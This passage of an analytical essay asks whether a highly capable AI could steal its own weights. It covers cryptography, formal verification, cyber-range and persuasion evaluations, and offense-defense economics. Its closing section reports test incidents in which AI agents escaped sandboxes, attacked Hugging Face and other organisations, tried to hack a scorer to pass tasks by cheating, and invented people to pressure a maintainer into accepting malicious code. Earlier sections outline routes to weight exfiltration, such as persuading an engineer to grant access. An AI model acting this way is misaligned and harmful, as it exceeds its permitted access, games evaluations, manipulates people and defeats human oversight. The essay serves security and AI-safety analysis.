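The energy argument also depends on the method of attack. On a quantum computer, Grover's algorithm could find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, so the energy minimum would no longer rule out the attack. The time required still would, because most of the steps must be done in sequence, and at a billion steps per second they would take about 10²² years. Landauer's minimum itself applies only to computers that erase information, and physicists know in principle how to compute without erasing any.

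### Hardness that nobody has proved

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has to guess. A cleverer attacker would look for a shortcut, and for nearly all ciphers in use, nobody has proved that there isn't one.

The main exception is the one-time pad, which Claude Shannon proved secure in the 1940s against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It needs a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. A developer who encrypted five terabytes of weights this way would have to guard five terabytes of key, which is little easier than guarding the weights themselves.

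Other ciphers depend on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that certain calculations take too long for anyone to finish. RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but if the primes are large enough, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. People trust AES, the usual cipher for files, because cryptographers have attacked it for decades without finding a practical shortcut.

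Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not prove that ciphers are secure. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A proof would show that some cases of these problems are hard, but a cipher is secure only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find.

### What AI mathematics did to the assumptions in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced new mathematics at an extraordinary rate, and some of it reached these assumptions.

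On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. According to ETH, the time needed to solve it grows exponentially with its size. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that hundreds of papers rely on ETH, and that at the time only Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, had confirmed the refutation.

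The computer scientist Scott Aaronson evidently believed it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent because of the refutation. He raised it to 96 when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of a related conjecture.

The refutation is of little direct use to a code-breaker. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version of the new algorithm does something cleverer than trying every possibility only on inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses; no computer could store an input that large.

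The second result came closer to ciphers that people use. Because a large quantum computer could break RSA, governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" replacements. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Both run faster because their lattices have extra algebraic structure. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, that exploits this structure.

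The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. Let *n* be the size of each structured part of the lattice. If an attack takes about 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c*, doubling *n* doubles the exponent. If it takes about 2^(*c*(log₂ *n*)²) steps, as a quasi-polynomial attack can, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the exponent by only about 27 per cent, since log₂ *n* goes from 8 to 9 and (9/8)² is about 1.27. Making *n* larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

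The findings did not break the standards themselves. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of independent cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions. Older attacks, themselves impractical, would take much less computation. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more parts. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use these standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry would make a mistake more likely.

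The algorithm may still get faster, though. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that, if the result was correct, the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and that researchers very often improve the constants that make such an algorithm slow. The review group also expects improvements, and mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use ordinary computers and build on the refutation of ETH.

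AI mathematics can also strengthen an assumption. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other three papers increased the company's confidence in lattices without the extra structure.

The publicly reported effects on other ciphers have been small. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that in July an Anthropic model improved the attacks on a weakened version of AES and on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. Neither result affected systems in use. Rumours of a fast way to factor large numbers circulated in late November, but Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) found no public demonstration of a practical attack on RSA.

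Some mathematicians expect worse. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, told The Times that all public-key cryptography was in danger, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*. He estimated that breaking it was no harder mathematically than proving the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic system had reportedly just done. But a model could prove the hypothesis only because it is true, while there may be no fast way to factor large numbers for any model to find.

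If a cipher can be broken, whoever finds out how has good reason to keep quiet and read other people's messages. Defenders might go on using the broken cipher for years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, American agencies have until the end of 2030 just to switch their most important systems to post-quantum methods of agreeing on keys.

The review group recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends systems whose ciphers engineers can replace quickly. This is good advice, but the two schemes in a hybrid are less independent than they look if one exceptional mathematician could break either of them.

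So the comparison with the Sun is correct about guessing, but greater intelligence still helps someone attack cryptography by changing which calculation is necessary. Nobody can say in advance how much it helps.

### Proving that software does what it should

Attackers exploit faulty software more often than they break ciphers, and formal verification deals with software directly. An engineer writes a specification, which states in precise logic what a program should do, and then proves that the program meets it for every possible input. Another program checks each step of the proof.

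The standard example is seL4, a kernel that researchers in Australia built. A kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and decides which programs may read which parts of memory, so a flaw in it can give an intruder the whole machine. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code can do only what the specification allows. Therefore, no input can make this code crash or write outside its own memory, two of the most common ways to break into other kernels. Researchers later proved that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

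These proofs depend on several assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, which translates the C code into machine instructions, worked correctly. Later work removed that assumption for some processors. The proofs still assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, that small pieces of code written directly for the hardware are correct, and that whoever sets up the system grants the right permissions. They also do not cover how long operations take, which an intruder can sometimes use to infer a secret.

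The assumption about processors has already failed. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that read protected memory through the side effects produced when a processor works ahead. A proof about C code can't rule out such attacks. They resemble Yudkowsky's example of the transistors that become a radio, because the attacker uses something missing from the defenders' model.

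Verification has nevertheless done well against human attackers. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that the American defence research agency DARPA ran on an unmanned helicopter running seL4. The hired hackers started with control of one non-critical part of the helicopter's software and couldn't get into the critical parts.

The main drawback has been the labour involved. The original proof for seL4, a fairly small program, ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years. AI may change this. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis fills 17.4 million lines of Lean. If models can write proofs on that scale, developers may soon be able to verify much larger programs.

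People will still have to check that each proof is about the right statement, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement it was given, but not that the statement says what people intended. Szeider compared the Lean statement of OpenAI's refutation with the paper and found that it expressed the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound than the paper claims. That difference did not undermine the refutation, but a similar one between a security specification and what the engineers meant could let an intruder in.

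### Provably safe AI

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to extend this approach to AI itself. Their 2023 paper *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* proposes that people should run a powerful AI only on hardware, and only with software, that comes with a proof of meeting human specifications. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

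Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. An untrusted AI much smarter than its owners could therefore write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small, simple checker could verify the proof. The owners would have to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that researchers will learn to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program, which would be much easier to verify. They want chips that refuse to run unapproved code and erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them.

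The LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) replies that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that we don't have good enough models of the things we care about most. To prove that an AI will never help anyone make a dangerous virus, for example, we would need a precise account of how viruses affect human bodies and accurate data about the world in which the AI acts. Dickson also doubts that AI will supply such models soon. Someone would also have to keep inspecting the physical machines to check that they still matched the proof.

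These objections are convincing against proofs that an AI will do no harm in the world, but they don't undermine the more modest parts of the proposal. Engineers can specify "no unsigned program runs on this chip" without any theory of human biology, and they know how to prove things about small programs. The plan to rewrite a neural network as readable code is the most speculative part, and nobody had done it for a leading language model when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote.

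Building a whole AI this way would require the reversal of industry practice that Aguirre describes, but a developer could start much sooner with the computers around the model.

### The routes that remain

Suppose a developer encrypts its stored weights with a 256-bit key, runs its coding assistant on a verified kernel that gives it no access to them, and verifies the software on the device that limits outgoing data. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the assistant can't get the weights by exploiting a bug in the kernel's C code or by sending a message that makes the device exceed its limit, and anyone who steals the encrypted file can't guess the key. Each measure removes a branch from the attack tree, and a more intelligent attacker can't restore that branch unless it can overturn an assumption.

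But a model can't ordinarily run on encrypted weights. The machines that serve it to customers keep a readable copy in memory, and the key has to be somewhere too. An attacker would look for the copy or the key, perhaps through a flaw in the processor or through the unverified software around the kernel, which is usually far larger than the kernel itself.

The assistant might also persuade the engineer who sets the permissions to give it access to the weights. The verified kernel would then enforce the new permission exactly as its specification requires.

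## Whether general capability carries over to particular security tasks

To reach a readable copy of the weights, the assistant would need particular skills, such as breaking through a network or talking an engineer into changing a permission. If one underlying ability drives performance on everything, a model that improves in general should improve at these too. Researchers have compared AI with people at attacking networks, persuading people, forecasting events and doing laboratory biology, all of which matter for security, and the gains have been very uneven.

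### Attacking a network that nobody is defending

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one named The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this.

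In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before, so some of the improvement is probably real.

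When an attack takes many steps, a small gain in ability at each step can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that usually does. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes 30 per cent of the time then succeeds at each step with probability 0.3^(1/32), or about 0.963. To finish 60 per cent of the time, it needs about 0.984, which is only two percentage points higher. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative.

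AISI also has some evidence that hacking improves along with other skills. For a set of shorter hacking tasks, it measures task length by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length, called the time horizon, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For general software engineering, results from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

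The two rates are close, as we would expect if the same improvements drive both. However, hacking is largely software work, so this is weak evidence about whether the gains extend to something like persuasion. AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy to measure further gains. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Results depend on how much computing a tester uses as well as on the model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for a run added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off.

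On some security tasks, the choice of model makes little difference. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes teams that used AI to look for flaws in government code. They got the best results by giving models narrow jobs within a structured process. With a good enough set-up, many leading and near-leading models scanned code about equally well. Scanning a file is a short task, so small differences in reliability have less chance to accumulate than in a long attack.

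### A harder range with no planted route

AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to resist AI for much longer. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it.

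| Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automatic protection on its computers. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. They had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research domain's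 main administrator account.

A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A skilled human tester would probably charge more than $168 for a day.

This is better evidence of carry-over than the results on The Last Ones, because AISI had not planted a route for the models to find. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, using knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. That looks much more like general problem-solving than repeating memorised attacks.

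The improvement from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it did not extend to every hacking skill. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, against 94 per cent for Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 per cent for Sol. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51 per cent.

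### What a simulated break-in can show

Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Help Net Security also reports that AISI turned off some Windows protections for login secrets because they worked badly in the simulation, and that it disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking.

Suppose each step of a 32-step attack has a 5 per cent chance of alerting a security team that would stop it. An attacker that never made a technical mistake would finish about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²), compared with every time on a cyber range where alarms have no consequences. The 5 per cent is invented, and nobody can work out the real figure from a range without defenders.

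The models also had an unintended advantage, because a misconfigured router let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumped compromise". This advantage makes the result weaker evidence about attackers outside the network. It matters less for a coding assistant that already works inside one, and real companies misconfigure routers too.

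The goal was also much smaller than stealing weights. The hash is only 16 bytes and would pass through almost any limit on outgoing data, whereas the weights take up terabytes. An administrator's account could help an intruder reach the weights, but the test did not measure whether the models could extract a file that large.

Success on a cyber range shows that a model can carry out the technical steps, but not how often it would beat a defended target. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he adds that it is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Irregular's tests support his caution, since GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened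 targets.

But many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI also regards its results as a minimum, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could help the models. The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't guarantee that the model would fail for a more determined attacker.

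### Persuading people

A persuasive model could avoid much of the technical work by getting an employee to do it. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

These are demanding human baselines, although debate champions train to persuade judges, which may be a different skill from changing a stranger's mind. The canvassers are a more useful comparison because they raise money for a living and a donation costs the giver something.

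The new study does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which covered only acts against people's self-interest. As they pointed out about an earlier test, people often give to charity willingly.

The study does weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, which is that trained humans are already close to the limit. Professional canvassers were evidently far from the limit for donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could plausibly reply that people resist harmful requests much more firmly, so the limit there is lower, but that claim needs separate evidence.

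An earlier experiment came closer to testing self-interest. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers to an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a financial incentive to succeed. The model was better at steering people towards both right and wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less as a result.

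That study involved harm to the people persuaded, but its human persuaders were not trained professionals, so it does not refute the prediction either. The other study used experts but showed no clear harm to the people they persuaded. The prediction has not been refuted mainly because nobody has studied expert persuaders and clear harm together, and a company would be unwise to rely on it.

Phishing, or tricking someone by message into clicking a link or giving away a password, is closer to what an intruder would do. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 participants. The emails that AI researched and wrote by itself got 54 per cent of recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts, while generic phishing emails got 12 per cent. The groups were small, but the AI roughly matched the experts even with models that are now old.

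More capable models tend to be more persuasive, but specific training matters more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The researchers expected both to matter more than making models larger. Similarly, Leela's developers found that ordinary networks played badly at odds until they had special training.

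The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The inaccuracy is a drawback for an honest campaign but would hardly hinder someone trying to deceive an engineer.

### Forecasting events

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. Forecasting matters less than hacking for a single theft, but an attacker who could foresee how a government or company would respond could plan a much longer campaign.

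The forecasting website Metaculus runs a tournament each season in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in summer 2025. An AI system has since won a tournament, so AI can now compete with the best individual forecasters.

Winning one forecasting cup is limited evidence of superior skill. A season has a modest number of questions, and luck helps decide which of several good forecasters comes first. If ten of a hundred equally skilled entrants were AI systems, an AI system would win about one cup in ten by chance.

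Beating every individual is also easier than beating a team, because combining forecasts cancels some of the errors. Researchers often score a forecast by its squared error, called the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. Suppose one person gives an event a 60 per cent chance, another gives it 100 per cent, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0, for an average of 0.08. The average of their forecasts, 80 per cent, would have scored 0.04.

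The Brier score also makes the idea of irreducible error precise. If an event really has probability *q* and someone forecasts *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Skill can reduce only the second term. For an event with a true probability of 90 per cent, even a perfect forecaster would score 0.09 on average. But nobody knows the true probabilities of elections and wars, so we can't tell how much of a team's score is unavoidable.

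ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a version of this score adjusted for question difficulty. In October 2025, the combined forecasts of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, scored 0.081, and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

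General capability therefore seems to carry over to forecasting, but more slowly than to hacking. The prediction has not failed, because a win against individuals does not show that AI can meaningfully outperform a trained team. The cups also cover many subjects besides geopolitics. Still, the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025, and a large, repeated lead over trained teams would refute it.

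### Working in a biology laboratory

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the escaped AI starts a pandemic, which requires somebody or something to do laboratory work. Models have performed impressively on written questions about such work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Götting and colleagues in 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialities.

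In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether that knowledge helps people do the work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, the study's main measure, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group.

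That is about four people against five, which is no evidence that AI made things worse. The result is also only weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

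The trial shows that a model's scoring above experts on a written test does not guarantee that it will be much help in the lab. The trial did not measure what a trained biologist could do with the same help, and its models dated from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do.

### Why some skills improve faster than others

A hacker finds out within seconds whether a command worked, while a biologist may wait a week to learn that the cells have died. A failed command also usually has almost no consequences, and a program can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon, so it may well succeed even if each attempt has only a small chance of working.

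Quick feedback also makes a skill easier to train. A developer can have a model attempt millions of hacking exercises and let a computer check the results. Persuasion is slower to check because people have to respond, although a company with many users could collect responses quickly. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and questions about past events are useful only if the model doesn't already know what happened.

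Laboratory work also depends on tacit skill, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising when cells look unhealthy. A model can describe the warning signs, but a novice still has to notice them and have hands steady enough to respond. A model that controlled a well-equipped robotic laboratory would avoid part of this difficulty.

These reasons also explain why general capability carries over to some hacking tasks better than others. An attacker looking for a flaw gets quick feedback and can easily try again. One trying to stay hidden may never learn which action raised the alarm, and a single mistake can end the attack. A defender can therefore make general capability less useful to an attacker by giving little feedback and making failures hard to recover from.

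### Where "superhuman" is justified

| Task | Human comparison | Is AI better? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a network with nobody responding | Mostly estimates of how long experts would need | Partly supported: AI completes very long attacks cheaply, but AISI's ranges do not directly compare it with human teams |
| Attacking a network with a capable security team | None in these tests | Untested |
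| Winning arguments and raising donations | Debate champions and professional canvassers | Supported, though mainly by one preprint |
| Persuading people against their own interests | Paid amateurs, and experts in phishing | Partly supported: better than the amateurs and about equal to the experts |
| Forecasting against individuals | Entrants in the Metaculus cups | Partly supported: one AI system has won |
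| Forecasting against trained teams | Superforecasters | Not supported: the team was ahead in 2025 |
| Answering written questions about virology | Expert virologists | Supported |
| Helping novices in the laboratory | Novices with only the internet | Not supported for mid-2025 models and untested for those of 2026 |

A developer guarding its weights should assume that a leading model can do much of the technical work of moving through an ordinary network and is at least as persuasive as a skilled human attacker. The tests give much less reason to assume the model could stay hidden while copying several terabytes. An overall capability score would not have shown this difference, because GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at breaking in but barely better at evading detection.

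## Whether access limits and defenders can outweigh a more capable attacker

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, so a better model does not automatically help someone trying to steal the weights. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that when both sides put in more effort, the increase often helps the attacker up to a certain level and the defender after that.

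They compare this to building a wall along a border. An invader can easily go around a wall that covers half the border, but a wall along the whole border may stop him, so doubling the wall's length much more than doubles its value. Similarly, a defender who invests little leaves gaps, and an attacker with more resources can exploit more of them. Once the defender can cover everything, extra resources no longer help the attacker.

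### A finite stock of flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to zero-days, software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, and the two sides put in enough effort to find *A* and *D* of them respectively. The attacker can then expect to hold

E = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

zero-days. The fraction (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N* is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

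| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker finds as many | Zero-days if the attacker finds twice as many, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the defender has found few flaws, an attacker who is twice as good at finding them holds twice as many zero-days. Once the defender has found 90 flaws, being twice as good makes little difference, because there are only so many flaws to find.

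The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. In practice developers add flaws whenever they write code, so a defender has to find them faster than they appear. But if both sides search with similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this helps the defender.

Defenders used to be far from finding every flaw. An older estimate by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, put the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find at 9 per cent in young software and 0.8 per cent in mature products. Under the formula, a defender who has found a given share of all flaws also knows that share of the flaws an attacker has found. If we read the overlap as that share, defenders had found less than a tenth of all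 flaws, and extra effort on both sides would still have helped attackers.

Counting zero-days also overstates the defender's advantage, because an intruder may need only one. If ten flaws remain and the attacker has an even chance of finding each, its chance of missing all ten is only about one in a thousand. The defender would have to find 99 of the 100 flaws to cut the attacker's chance of having a zero-day to one half.

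In some contests, the defender never gains the advantage, even as both sides commit more resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship shooting down missiles, each of which has some chance of getting past the interceptors. If both sides double the number they fire, twice as many missiles hit the ship. Phishing may work the same way, since a filter that stops 99 per cent of messages lets through ten in a thousand and a hundred in ten thousand.

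### Who searches first and how fast patches arrive

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has written a patch and the users have installed it. Suppose that on day 0 an attacker searches a program with 100 flaws and finds each with probability 0.5. The table gives the average number of flaws the attacker can use over the next 60 days.

| Timing | Defender finds 50 | Defender finds 90 |
|---|---|---|
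| Defender searches early and users have installed the patches by day 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Both search on day 0 and users install the patches 14 days later | 31 | 16 |
| Defender searches on day 30 and users install the patches 14 days later | 43 | 38 |
| Both search on day 0 and users install the patches 60 days later | 50 | 50 |

A more thorough search helps a great deal when patches arrive before the attacker starts, but not at all when they take 60 days. The order matters because the attacker can use a flaw until the defender patches it.

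Defenders must also invest in security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that the later advantage to defence assumes companies will do so. A company that doesn't will remain at a disadvantage however good the available tools become.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in critical software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these organisations found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. By October, Anthropic had found about 5,500 more in its own scans of open-source software.

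Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports a little over 9,300 patches so far, about 7 per cent of the total, based on data from only 33 organisations. If a defender in the example found 90 flaws but fixed only 7 per cent of them, an attacker who had found 50 could still use about 47.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of its findings in open-source software, and Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has been following it. The September figures below come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

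| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings Anthropic claims | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not security flaws.

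The ledger may undercount fixes, since its entries can lag behind the software. Many of the findings are also probably minor, and VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that it attributes to Anthropic. But both sets of figures suggest that AI has sped up finding flaws far more than fixing them, which is dangerous for defenders because attackers don't have to fix anything.

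Developers can partly avoid the backlog by reducing the amount of code outsiders can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for unnecessary exposure in 25 open-source projects. After one such report, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, cut the amount of code outsiders could reach by about 20 per cent. This protects against every flaw in the code they closed off, including flaws nobody has found, so it works even when the attacker is better than the defender at finding them.

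### Breaches by models under test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had attacked real organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. In all three cases, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that protect the public versions to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they could install software through an internal service. They exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet and exchange messages. In July they ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and took some private data. They later gained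 administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had already worked out the answers by cheating, but thought the scorer would check how they got the answers. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

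METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe such agents as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motive is still fairly credible because they could read the written reasoning of the agents under investigation as well as see what those agents did.

After the attack became public, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations during six runs. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

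At AISI, the testers had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says that several attempts came close to succeeding.

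AISI could not determine to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible in some runs, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it.

### How quickly somebody noticed

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems within days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down the tests within about an hour.

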